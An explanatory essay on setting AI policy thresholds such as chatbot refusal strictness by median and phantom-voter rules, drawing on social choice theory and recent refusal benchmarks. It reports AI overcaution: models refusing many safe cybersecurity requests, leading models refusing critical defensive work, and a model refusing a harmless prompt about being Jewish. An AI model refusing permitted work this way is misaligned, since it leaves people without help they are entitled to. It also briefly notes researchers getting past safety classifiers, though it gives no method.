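# Setting AI policy thresholds by median and phantom-voter rules

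## The problem: one number, many voters, and a reason to lie

A median voting rule lets a group choose a single number. Each member writes down the value they most prefer, and the rule selects the middle one. Economists usually illustrate it with tax rates, committee budgets or the office thermostat. Some choices about AI systems can also be expressed as a number, such as how readily a chatbot refuses requests, how explicit its content may be, or how much risk a company may accept when it releases a model. People disagree about these numbers, and a developer or regulator who asks them needs a way to combine their answers. Averaging, the method most people would choose, gives voters a reason to lie.

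Suppose a panel of five people votes on how strict a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0, where it answers nearly everything, to 1, where it refuses anything that might do harm. Their preferred values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. If everyone votes honestly, the mean is 2.3/5 = 0.46 and the median is 0.3.

The 0.3 voter finds 0.46 too strict. If she reports 0 instead, the total drops to 2.0 and the mean to 0.40, which is closer to what she wants. The 0.8 voter has the opposite complaint. He reports 1, and the mean rises to 0.50. Here is what the same two lies do under each rule:

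| Ballots | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All five honest | 0.46 | 0.3 |
| The 0.3 voter reports 0 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| The 0.8 voter reports 1 | 0.50 | 0.3 |

Under the median rule, the voter who prefers 0.3 already gets her favourite outcome, so lying can only make the result worse for her. The voter who prefers 0.8 can't gain by lying either. If he reports anything from 0.3 upward, the median stays at 0.3, and if he reports less than 0.3, he moves the outcome further from 0.8 (a ballot of 0.25 makes the strictness 0.25). The same reasoning applies to the other three voters.

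Nearly everyone has an incentive to lie under the mean, so a larger electorate doesn't solve the problem, even though each voter gains less by lying. With a thousand voters, one ballot moves the mean by at most a thousandth of the scale. But suppose the five voters keep adjusting their ballots until nobody can do better by changing again. The three low voters end up at 0, the two high voters at 1, and the mean is 0.40. Replacing each of them with two hundred like-minded people leaves the mean at 0.40. The ballots are then nearly useless as a record of opinion, since a 0 could come from someone who wants 0.1 or someone who wants 0.3. If only some voters know to exaggerate, they gain at the expense of those who answer honestly.

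### What it takes to make honesty safe

The *setting* is the number the group has to choose, scaled from 0 to 1; in the panel it is strictness. A voter's *peak* is the value she likes best, and her *ballot* is the value she reports. A voter has *single-peaked preferences* if, on each side of her peak, she likes outcomes less the farther they are from it. If her peak is p, she prefers y to x whenever x < y ≤ p or p ≤ y < x. The definition doesn't restrict how she compares outcomes on opposite sides of her peak, so a voter with peak 0.3 may prefer 0.5 to 0.2, or the reverse. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20 per cent, for whom it would be odd to rank 70 per cent second and 40 per cent third.

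A rule is *strategyproof* if no voter can get a better outcome by reporting something other than their peak, whatever the other voters report. Voters therefore don't need polls or guesses about anyone else to decide what to report. The median is strategyproof if preferences are single-peaked, but the mean, as the panel shows, is not.

That proviso matters because Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every significant voting system in which chance plays no role leaves some room for strategic voting. Mark Satterthwaite published a version in 1975, and the result is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Bonifacio (2023), in *Trade-off between manipulability and dictatorial power*, states it for cases where there are more than two alternatives and voters may rank them in any order. If the rule is unanimous, meaning that an alternative wins if everybody puts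 it first, then it is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

Single-peakedness drops the assumption that voters may rank the alternatives in any order. Of the six ways to rank the settings 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, it rules out the two that put 0.4 last. This restriction is enough to ensure that the median rule gives no voter a reason to lie. It also prevents an older problem, the majority cycle, in which one majority prefers a to b, another prefers b to c, and a third prefers c to a. In the simplest cycle, with three voters, each alternative is ranked last by one voter, which can't happen here because no voter may rank the middle alternative last.

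If the assumption fails, a voter can gain by lying. Suppose the 0.8 voter wants a strict chatbot but would rather have a very permissive one than a half-strict one, so he prefers 0.2 to 0.3. By reporting 0, he moves the median from 0.3 to 0.2 and gets a result he likes better.

With an even number of voters, the median is usually taken to be the midpoint of the two middle ballots, which can give voters a reason to lie. If four voters have peaks at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, the midpoint is 0.25, but the voter at 0.3 can move it to exactly 0.3 by reporting 0.4. A strategyproof version has to fix in advance which of the two middle ballots counts. The plain median belongs to a family of strategyproof rules, many of which count fixed extra ballots, called phantoms, along with the real ones.

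### Galton's cranks and Black's committee

The statistician Francis Galton argued for the middle value in *Nature* in 1907, before there was a theory of strategic voting. According to Karl Pearson's biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, he had in mind a jury assessing damages and a committee fixing a grant of money. Galton thought each member should have equal authority, which the average doesn't give them. Pearson's chapter *Statistical Investigations* quotes Galton's complaint that the average gives voting power to cranks "in proportion to their crankiness".

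In a later letter, Galton (1907) argued that the verdict must be the median because a majority of the voters considers every other estimate too high or too low. He added that removing any one value shifts the median by only half a place, but may shift the mean a great deal in a small group. In the panel, for example, removing the 0.9 voter lowers the mean from 0.46 to 0.35 and leaves the median somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3.

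Galton's own data came from a competition to guess the dressed weight of an ox, with about 800 entries. The median guess was 1,207 lb and the mean was 1,197 lb, so the mean was closer to the true weight of 1,198 lb. This doesn't hurt his argument, which concerned equal votes rather than accuracy. If a panel were estimating a fact about a chatbot, such as how often it gives dangerous advice, the mean might well be the better tool. Galton's point about majorities has more force when people want different things, as they do about how strict the chatbot should be.

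Galton was worried about cranks who sincerely held extreme views. A voter who wants 0.8 but reports 1 has the same effect on the average as a crank who really wants 1, so the remedy for cranks also helps with liars.

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black supplied the missing assumption, that preferences are single-peaked. In *Aggregation and Social Choice*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) summarise his result that the median voter's favourite outcome then beats any alternative in a simple majority vote. On the panel, the voters at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 all prefer 0.3 to any higher setting, and the voters at 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 all prefer it to any lower one. The mean of the honest reports, 0.46, would therefore lose to 0.3 by three votes to two.

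Black was thinking of committees that vote on motions, and his natural case was a numerical quantity such as the legal school-leaving age. Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, a set of seminar slides on the paper, points out that Black assumed members would vote as they really felt. But she also lists among the consequences of his theorem that no voter or group of voters can get an outcome they like better by voting some other way. Even if the two strict voters on the panel coordinated their votes, they could not raise the median above 0.3.

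All this depends on voters choosing a single number. Caplin and Nalebuff note that Black's conclusion does not extend to choices that differ in more than one dimension. Their own substitute, which concerns the mean voter's favourite, needs further conditions and a 64 per cent majority rule. If a panel voted on strictness and explicitness together, every combination might lose to some other.

### Averaging people's values for machines

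A small number of people inside companies currently make most of the consequential design choices about AI systems. Proposals to include more people need a way to combine their answers, and one influential early proposal used the average. It grew out of the Moral Machine, an online project in which millions of people chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable accident involving a self-driving car. In 2018 Noothigattu and colleagues proposed inferring a list of weights from each person's choices, with one weight for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of people killed or whether they were passengers or pedestrians. They would then average the weights over the population, and the car would pick whichever outcome scored higher using the averaged weights.

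Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out what such averaging does to a minority. Their model has two groups, each with identical members who report their weights directly. Each list of weights can be drawn as an arrow of length one. Only the arrow's direction affects the car's choices, and the angle between the two groups' arrows determines how often the groups disagree. At 90 degrees they rank half of all pairs of outcomes differently, and at 180 degrees they rank all of them differently. The average is the sum of the two arrows, each weighted by its group's relative size.

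Even when everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its proportional share of disputed cases, and the shortfall grows as the disagreement widens. In the model, a minority of 40 per cent wins about 37 per cent of disputes when the arrows are at right angles, and only about 26 per cent when they are 150 degrees apart.

Strategic reporting makes this much worse. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that cancels the sideways pull and leaves the average pointing where the majority wants it. But a minority that makes up a share α of the population can turn the average away from the majority's reported arrow by at most arcsin(α/(1−α)), which is about 42 degrees for a minority of 40 per cent. Feffer and colleagues show that a stable pair of reports, in which neither group would gain by changing its own, exists only if the angle between the true arrows is less than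 180 degrees minus that maximum, or about 138 degrees in this example. When a stable pair exists, the majority wins every dispute.

This theorem describes a stylised model, not actual votes, and real groups are not uniform. It also does not carry over unchanged to a single number on a bounded scale. The three permissive voters on the panel cannot report a number below 0, so even when everyone exaggerates, the mean is 0.40, which is higher than any of the three would like. The limits of the scale give the strict minority some protection that it would not have if the permissive voters could report ever lower numbers.

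According to Feffer and colleagues, taking the median of each weight separately is strategyproof in their setting, meaning no voter can gain by lying, but the majority still wins every dispute, and now it does so even when everyone is honest. They suggest that this might count as worse than averaging. It happens because if more than half the ballots are identical, the middle one is among them. Suppose three members of the panel wanted 0.2 and two wanted 0.9. The median would be 0.2, and it would stay there if the two moved to 0.5 or to 1, or if they cared ten times as much as the others.

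Feffer and colleagues also discuss drawing one voter at random and adopting that voter's preferences. Gibbard's theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only rules without chance. The draw is strategyproof, and a 40 per cent minority gets its way 40 per cent of the time. The usual objection is that the outcome depends too much on luck. On the panel, there would be a two-in-five chance of setting strictness at 0.8 or more, though three of the five members want 0.3 or less.

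More recently, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) briefly recommended medians for AI thresholds in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They match each stage of building a machine-learning system, from the first decision to allow it through to its behaviour in use, to a known type of voting problem. They argue that, at the first stage, the people affected should decide which measurements a finished system must pass before deployment, and at what level. For example, people might accept a system that filters job applications only if it shows sufficiently low bias. Bachmann and colleagues suggest choosing the numerical levels with median-based procedures because these limit the influence of outliers and strategic voting.

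The paper's one-sentence suggestion concerns the threshold for deployment rather than a setting such as refusal strictness, though the logic would be similar. The paper does not specify which median rule to use or whether to add phantoms, and it treats the joint choice of measurements and thresholds as an open problem. It also states that it neither evaluates concrete mechanisms nor presents empirical studies. It supports the suggestion with a citation to the theory of voting on a line, which is solid.

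The proposal also differs from the theory in what voters report. Bachmann and colleagues describe voters who state minimum requirements, the least they would insist on before approving a system, but the theory requires each voter's peak, the outcome they like best with all its drawbacks considered. Someone who would tolerate a 5 per cent gap in error rates between two groups of applicants may well prefer no gap at all. If the rule takes the median of the reported numbers, that person has an incentive to report zero instead of 5. The median removes the incentive to lie only when voters are asked for their peak.

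## Turning an AI policy into a number people can vote on

The panel needs to vote on strictness only if its members have to share one setting. Otherwise, each member could use their preferred setting, which would be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. Most people would be happy to let users choose a chatbot's tone or answer length this way, since a bad choice mostly affects the person who made it.

Strictness is harder to leave to the user because the harm from an answer often falls on someone outside the conversation. A person who wants help breaking into a hospital's computers will pick a strictness of 0 if allowed, and the patients have no say. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, including the general public, and warn that people often disregard harms to outsiders when deciding whether to build a system at all.

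### A floor, a ceiling or a default

Harm to outsiders justifies a common number, but not everyone has to use that number as their setting. It could be a floor, the lowest strictness any user may choose; a ceiling, the highest strictness a business may impose on its chatbot's users; or a default, the strictness for people who don't choose a setting. A floor protects outsiders from users, but a default doesn't stop a determined user, who can change it.

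Voters have to know which of these they are voting on, since the same person may want a different number for each. If the 0.8 voter only dislikes seeing risky material himself, a floor of 0.2 may suit him, because he can still choose 0.8 for his own use. If he worries about what strangers do with the answers, he will want the floor at 0.8 too.

Claude Fable 5, which the AI developer Anthropic released in June 2026, mixes common and personal settings. Automated safety checks run on every user's requests, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. When the checks block a request, a less capable model normally answers instead. Users can turn off this automatic switch so that the conversation pauses, but the page describes no way to turn off the checks. Anthropic also sells the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, as Claude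 Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations that defend computer systems, so these organisations have a different floor from the general public.

Refusals can also hurt outsiders. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Leading models refused to help with critical defensive work, so Hugging Face switched to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A ceiling on strictness might have helped.

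The episode also shows that a floor binds only the users of the system that has it. Saebo and colleagues sent 1,290 cybersecurity requests to each of ten models. The three open-weight models refused 5, 10 and 0 of them. Voters deciding how much inconvenience to accept for a floor should know how easily an attacker can switch to a system without one.

### The dials that exist now

The closest thing to an adjustable strictness setting now in use is the cut-off on a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests and replies. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competitor. The cut-off determines how clearly safe a request must look before Fable 5 will answer it.

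Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. A wider margin blocks more dangerous requests, but also more harmless ones. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and in early data fewer than 5 per cent of sessions involved a switch to a weaker model. That average is a poor guide to a biologist's experience, because Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch.

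Anthropic has since moved its cut-offs in both directions. In June, Amazon researchers found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding. In August, Anthropic announced a change that cut biology-related switches by about 85 per cent (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

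The August change affected more than how strict the classifier was. Anthropic rewrote its rules and retrained it, and it became better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, which could serve either a good or a bad purpose. The next version also changed in more than strictness. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, yet they blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch.

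A raw cut-off is a poor thing to vote on because the same number blocks different requests after each retraining. It makes more sense for voters to choose the behaviour they want and for engineers to find the cut-off that produces it. The same applies to the filter levels a developer can offer business customers, such as blocking only content rated high-risk or blocking anything rated medium-risk and above.

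Saebo and colleagues propose a dial that comes closer to measuring behaviour. It limits which proofs of concept a model may supply. These are small demonstrations that a software flaw is real, which defenders use to test repairs and attackers use as a starting point. The researchers rate each demonstration from 1 to 4 by how close it brings an attacker to a working attack. Level 1 only shows that the flaw can be reached, level 2 gives the attacker a limited effect, level 3 provides a strong and reusable attack technique, and level 4 is a working attack or nearly one. The dial, k, is the highest level the model may supply, so the model refuses every demonstration at k = 0 and provides them all at k = 4.

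To check whether these levels correspond to anything real, researchers gave two AI models a working demonstration and asked them to build a full attack. With a level 4 demonstration, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without it. With a level 3 demonstration, its successes rose from 14 to 17 out of 24, and MiMo V2.6 Pro's rose from 11 to 18. So moving k from 2 to 3 gives attackers measurable help, which voters can weigh against the help it gives defenders.

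Other AI policies would need their own scales. A limit on explicitness would set how graphic a reply may be, and raising it would allow material that some adults want and others would rather no child saw. A limit on release risk would be the highest probability of a specified harm, over a specified period, at which a company may release a model. Raising it would bring models out sooner and expose more people to the harm. The panel should vote only on this limit, because whether a particular model's risk falls below it is a question of fact, like the weight of Galton's ox.

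Risk scales often have unequal steps. On Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), each step from 0 to 4 is several times more serious than the one before. The choice of units affects the outcome under some phantom rules, though not under the plain median.

### Two kinds of error

At every strictness setting, a model wrongly refuses some requests and wrongly answers others, and voters need to know how many of each to choose sensibly. *OPIUM* (2026) measured this trade-off within a single model by turning up a refusal vector, a pattern that researchers add to the model's internal activity to make it refuse more. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, the vector cut the share of harmful prompts that got through from 32.5 to 14.1 per cent, but it also cut the share of harmless prompts that received a full answer by about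 as much, from 56.3 to 38.4 per cent.

A refined version of the control lowered the figure for harmful prompts only to 27.5 per cent, but it raised full answers to harmless prompts to 61.3 per cent. Both figures were better than the original model's, so the original trade-off was not the best available.

Differences between models can be much larger. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, many of them small or several generations old, and found almost no correlation between the two error rates. These are four of their results on one benchmark:

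| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

A panel doesn't need to vote between Qwen and Airavata, because Qwen does better on both error rates. Disagreement about values matters only when one option has a lower rate of one error but a higher rate of the other, as with Qwen and DeepSeek. Before the vote, the organisers should remove every option that another option beats on both error rates.

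The most detailed figures on current models come from Saebo and colleagues' November 2026 benchmark. With k set at 2, it contains 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones. Of the safe requests, 430 are for finding and explaining a flaw and 157 are for a low-risk demonstration. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but also refused 28 to 62 per cent of the safe ones.

All five did this by refusing every demonstration, whatever its risk level. A rule of answering every request for an explanation and refusing everything else would have meant answering 73 per cent of the safe requests. GPT-6 Astra came closest to that rule and answered 72 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 did answer some demonstrations, but it refused more of the low-risk ones (93 per cent) than the high-risk ones (76 per cent). If a panel had voted for k = 2, none of the ten models could have delivered it, so organisers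 should check that a model can deliver a setting before they put it on the ballot.

99.5 per cent of the closed models' refusals came from the companies' content filters or from switches to another model, rather than from the main model declining, so a vote on how strict these products should be would in practice be a vote on the filters.

The overall refusal rate is a bad choice for the number on the ballot, because a voter who chose 40 per cent would not be specifying which requests a model should refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same protein-design tasks in three versions, which differed only in how dangerous the target protein was. Refusal rates ranged from under 1 per cent to about 95 per cent. Grok 4.20 best separated dangerous targets from harmless ones, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate.

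### Making 0.3 mean the same thing to everyone

A vote of 0.3 is useless if one voter takes it to mean "refuses bomb recipes" and another takes it to mean "refuses most medical questions". The remedy is to show all voters the same requests and the AI's actual replies at several points on the scale.

Anthropic's description of its cybersecurity classifiers offers a starting point. It sorts requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, with examples of each. An illustrative strictness scale could refuse one more category at each step:

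| Request | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write ransomware | answers | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Develop an exploit for a security test | answers | answers | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Scan publicly accessible systems | answers | answers | answers | refuses | refuses |
| Fix a known flaw in some code | answers | answers | answers | answers | refuses |

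A value between two columns means refusing part of a category, starting with its riskiest requests. At 0.3 the chatbot would refuse all prohibited requests and the riskiest fifth of the high-risk ones. Fable 5 would fall between 0.5 and 0.75, because Anthropic intends to block the two most dangerous categories and also blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests. The voter who chose 0.8 might be surprised to learn that his vote means refusing a fifth of ordinary requests, such as repairing known flaws. The samples are meant to give him a chance to reconsider.

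Experts disagree about how to rank requests by risk. Saebo and colleagues had three security specialists rate each demonstration. Pairs of specialists gave the same level only 52.5 per cent of the time, but they agreed 82.4 per cent of the time on whether a demonstration fell above or below the line between levels 2 and 3. A scale with a few well-separated levels is therefore easier to defend than one with a hundred, and the organisers should leave out samples whose level the experts dispute.

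Voters should see several versions of each request, not just one sample per level, along with the share that the model refuses, because a model's behaviour can depend on small details. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) tests groups of paraphrases for cases where a rewording that keeps the meaning turns an answer into a refusal. When Saebo and colleagues added a sentence explaining the user's purpose, such as a lab assignment or a penetration test for a client, GPT-5.6 Terra became less likely to refuse risky requests, while Claude Opus 5.5 became more likely to refuse safe ones.

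The samples should also separate which requests the chatbot refuses from how it refuses them. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a scale with five levels, which are a direct answer, a partial answer, a plain refusal, a refusal that cites policy, and a shutdown. This scale is nearly right for describing replies to voters, but its top level covers both chatbots that refuse related safe requests and chatbots that scold the user. A voter could easily want a chatbot that refuses many requests but does so politely.

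Weidener and colleagues grade replies on a scale with a useful middle level, partial compliance, where the model does the task but leaves out important parts. Half of the 18 frontier models they compared often did this on the most dangerous version of a task, which a simple count of refusals would not show. The lowest level, for replies that are off-topic or cut short, would not belong on a ballot because nobody wants a model to be cautious by giving broken answers.

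### Voters who dislike the middle

A clear scale doesn't guarantee single-peaked preferences. The 0.9 voter might think a partly strict filter gives false assurance. At 0.3 the company can advertise that its chatbot never writes ransomware, and hospitals may relax their defences even though the chatbot still helps with most break-ins. At 0.2 the company can't make that claim, so people stay on their guard. She likes 0.9 best but prefers 0.2 to 0.3, even though 0.3 is closer to 0.9.

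Like the 0.8 voter in the earlier example, she gains by reporting 0, which lowers the median from 0.3 to 0.2. If both of the people who wanted the strictest chatbot felt this way and reported 0, the median would fall to 0.1, and they would get one of the most permissive chatbots.

The lie could have backfired. If the middle voter had wanted 0.7 instead of 0.3, an honest ballot from the 0.9 voter would have given a result of 0.7, but her ballot of 0 would have given 0.2. To vote well, she now has to guess how the others will vote.

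Organisers can check for the problem in advance by asking a trial group to rank a few sample levels. A ranking is not single-peaked if it puts a level below others on both sides of it. The test is demanding, because only 16 of the 120 possible rankings of five levels are single-peaked. One odd ranking may be a slip, but if many people put the same middle level last, they probably have a reason, and the organisers should ask what it is.

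Economists call preferences single-dipped when a voter has a worst point and likes outcomes better the farther they are from it, as people often do with the site of a prison. The 0.9 voter would fit this description if her favourite were 1 and her worst point were, say, 0.4. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (Alcalde–Unzu, Gallo and Vorsatz, 2024) cites earlier proofs that if any voter may have either single-peaked or single-dipped preferences, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again, so a strategyproof rule with more than two possible outcomes has to be a dictatorship, however it is designed.

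Their own result assumes the organiser knows which voters are single-peaked and which are single-dipped. Every strategyproof rule then works in two steps. First, the single-peaked voters report their peaks, which narrows the choice to one outcome or two neighbouring ones. If two remain, the rule chooses between them using both the peaks and the worst points reported by the single-dipped voters.

On a scale marked in tenths, such a rule could use the other four ballots to shortlist 0.2 and 0.3, then let the false-assurance voter decide, and she would get 0.2 without lying. But if every value between 0 and 1 can win, no two outcomes are neighbours, so the single-dipped voters have no influence.

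The organiser must know each voter's kind, which is a serious obstacle. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues give the example of a dog park, where dog owners probably want it close and people who dislike dogs want it far away. A planner can find out who owns a dog, but there is no record of who thinks half-strict filters are worse than weak ones. If the organiser asked voters to declare this, they could lie about it too.

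In *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing*, Saporiti (2009) proved that the median and some of its phantom versions remain strategyproof if the voters can be lined up so that, for any two outcomes, everyone who prefers the first is on one side and everyone who prefers the second is on the other. This condition, called single-crossing, can hold even when some voters dislike the middle. It would suit a population in which people who care more about misuse lean towards the stricter option in every comparison.

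It doesn't solve the panel's problem. The 0.9 voter must stand at one end of the line because only she prefers 0.9 to 0.8. The 0.8 voter must stand next to her because they are the only two who prefer 0.9 to 0.3. But she prefers 0.2 to 0.3, as the 0.1 and 0.2 voters do, and he doesn't, so he stands between her and the others who share that preference.

### When the setting is really several questions

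Changing the question may be easier than changing the voting rule. The false-assurance voter cares about both how much the filter stops and how much the public thinks it stops. If the company had to publish what the filter lets through at each level, she might have no reason to prefer 0.2 to 0.3, and her preferences would then be single-peaked. When voters dislike the middle of a scale, the scale often combines two separate issues.

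Another sign is that voters who are asked how strict a policy should be ask what it covers. Anthropic runs separate classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, distillation and some kinds of AI development work. It tightened the cybersecurity classifier in June and loosened the biology one in August, and a single strictness number could not have represented both changes. A voter who wants 0.9 for biology and 0.2 for cybersecurity can't truthfully give one number for strictness in general.

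A voter's setting may also depend on who they assume is asking. For high-risk requests such as developing an exploit, Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful use differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, so some of the panel's disagreement may be about identity checks. The 0.2 and 0.8 voters might agree that professional testers should get help and anonymous strangers shouldn't, and differ only because each has a different user in mind.

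Another problem with voting on a single level of strictness is that models make more errors with some groups than with others. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate for harmless prompts on the same benchmark. In one case, an older Llama model refused to respond to a user who had written that they were proud to be Jewish. Airavata produced harmful replies to 9 per cent of hostile prompts about mental disability, its worst result for any group. Raising strictness would reduce harmful replies but increase refusals of harmless prompts, and lowering it would do the reverse. These faults should be corrected through better training rather than by a vote on strictness.

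Splitting a question has its own drawback. Taking separate medians for biology and cybersecurity gives voters no reason to misreport their preferences if what they want on one doesn't depend on the result of the other. But someone who would accept a permissive cybersecurity setting only if identity checks are strict has no fixed favorite setting to report until she knows the result of the vote on identity checks. Holding that vote first would let her answer the cybersecurity question honestly, but it would also give her a reason to use her first ballot to influence the second result.

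## The rules that cannot be gamed

The plain median is only one of the strategyproof rules for choosing a setting. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin identified all the strategyproof rules that are also anonymous and efficient. A rule is anonymous if swapping two voters' ballots never changes the outcome, and efficient if it never picks a setting when everyone would prefer another. With single-peaked preferences, the efficient settings are those from the lowest peak to the highest.

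Moulin considered rules that depend only on the voters' peaks. He proved that the anonymous, efficient and strategyproof ones are exactly those that return the median of the n voters' ballots and n − 1 fixed ballots. The fixed ballots can lie anywhere on the scale, and several can share a value. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, credits Border and Jordan with interpreting the fixed ballots as the peaks of "phantom" voters.

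*Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (2025) describes the rule as putting all 2n − 1 ballots in order and taking the n-th. The panel has five voters, so it needs four phantoms, and the fifth of the nine ballots wins. Suppose the phantoms are at 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. In order, the nine ballots are 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.9, so the outcome is 0.5.

No member of the panel asked for 0.5, and it would lose a majority vote to 0.3 by three to two. Phantoms in the interior of the scale can override the majority in this way, but they can't move the result outside the range of the real ballots. Only phantoms can lie below the lowest real ballot, and there are at most n − 1 of them, so the n-th ballot on the list can't be below it. By the same reasoning, the n-th ballot can't be above the highest real ballot.

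With n phantoms, the total number of ballots would be even, so there would be no single middle ballot. Adding one more phantom restores the middle ballot, but the phantoms then outnumber the voters. *Optimal Voting Rules* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2016) gives the extreme case, in which all n + 1 phantoms sit at the lowest alternative and it wins whatever the voters report. A milder case for the five-member panel would put three phantoms at 0.4 and three at 0.6. The outcome would then be the members' median if it fell between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise the nearer of those two limits. If all five members wanted 0.2, they would get 0.4.

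Such a rule is still anonymous and strategyproof. Moulin showed that, among rules that depend only on voters' peaks, the ones with both properties are exactly the medians with n + 1 phantoms. A legislature that wanted a legal minimum level of strictness might well accept the loss of efficiency, since the people voting may not be the people at risk.

### Why lying never pays

The proof that these rules are strategyproof works one voter at a time. The voter's peak is p, and x is the outcome when she reports p honestly.

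Suppose a voter submits her favourite threshold, p, and the median of all the ballots is x. If x equals p, she already has her favourite. If x is above p, she would like a lower outcome, but her ballot is already below the median. Changing it to any other value up to x has no effect, and changing it to a value above x either leaves the median at x or raises it, which is worse for her. If x is below p, the same argument applies in reverse.

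In this argument, the phantoms work like other people's ballots, because she can't change either. But the phantoms have to stay fixed. If the organisers waited for the votes and then put all four phantoms at the mean of the ballots, the median of the nine would be that mean, and everyone would have a reason to exaggerate again.

As with the plain median, the argument relies on single-peaked preferences, so a voter who thinks a half-strict filter gives false assurance still has a reason to lie when phantoms are added. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) studies how much such a voter needs to know about the other ballots to lie without risking a worse outcome.

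### Six test votes reveal the whole rule

More surprisingly, no other rules qualify. *New characterizations of strategy-proofness under single-peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2023) proves this mainly by showing that most ballots can move to the ends of the scale without affecting the outcome.

Suppose an organiser has an anonymous, strategyproof rule that depends only on peaks, but keeps its workings secret. The outcome of a vote is 0.5, and one member reported 0.2. What would the outcome have been if she had reported 0 instead?

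If the outcome is 0.5 and one voter changes her ballot from 0.2 to 0, the outcome can't fall. If it fell to between 0.2 and 0.5, a voter whose true peak is 0.2 would gain by reporting 0. If it fell below 0.2, she would gain if she minded strictness more than permissiveness, and the rule must prevent gains from misreporting under every single-peaked preference. The outcome can't rise either. If reporting 0 gave 0.6, a voter whose true peak is 0 would do better to report 0.2 and get 0.5. So the outcome stays at 0.5. By the same reasoning, any ballot above 0.5 can move up to 1 without changing the outcome.

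If nobody voted for the winning setting, every ballot can move to 0 or 1 in this way. Because the rule is anonymous, the outcome then depends only on how many ballots are at 1. A panel of five can have zero to five ballots at 1, so six test votes cover every case. With the phantoms above, the results would be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

These numbers are the phantoms. The first and last are the results of unanimous votes, so efficiency requires them to be 0 and 1. Together, a ballot at 0 and a ballot at 1 don't change the median, so only the four phantoms in between affect the result.

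The remaining case is an outcome that matches somebody's ballot. Suppose the panel's peaks were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The outcome would be 0.4, and it would stay there if the other four ballots moved to the ends, three to 0 and one to 1. If the 0.4 voter then reported 0, the outcome would be 0.25, and if she reported 1, it would be 0.5. If she reports any value between those two, that value is the outcome. Her ballot of 0.4 is therefore the median of itself and the two neighbouring phantoms, and it is also the median of the full list.

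Moulin assumed that the rule depends only on voters' peaks, the settings they most prefer. Weymark shows that this assumption is unnecessary, because any strategyproof and efficient rule has this property when preferences are single-peaked. An efficient rule must be able to produce every setting, since every voter might prefer that setting to all others. This leaves no gaps among the possible outcomes, so voters' views about settings other than their peaks can't affect the result without giving someone a reason to lie.

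A strategyproof rule can depend on more than members' peaks if it doesn't have to be efficient. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, give the example of a straight vote between 0 and 1. It is strategyproof because with two options nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. But a member whose peak is 0.3 might prefer either end, so her vote can't be predicted from her peak alone. The rule is inefficient because it picks an extreme even if all five members want 0.5.

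### Phantoms at the ends of the scale

Phantoms at 0 or 1 can never win unless someone votes for that value too. They only shift the count, so the outcome is always a real ballot. On the panel, the possibilities are:

| Phantoms at 0 | Phantoms at 1 | Winning ballot | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | lowest | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | second lowest | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | middle | 0.3 |
| 1 | 3 | fourth lowest | 0.8 |
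| 0 | 4 | highest | 0.9 |

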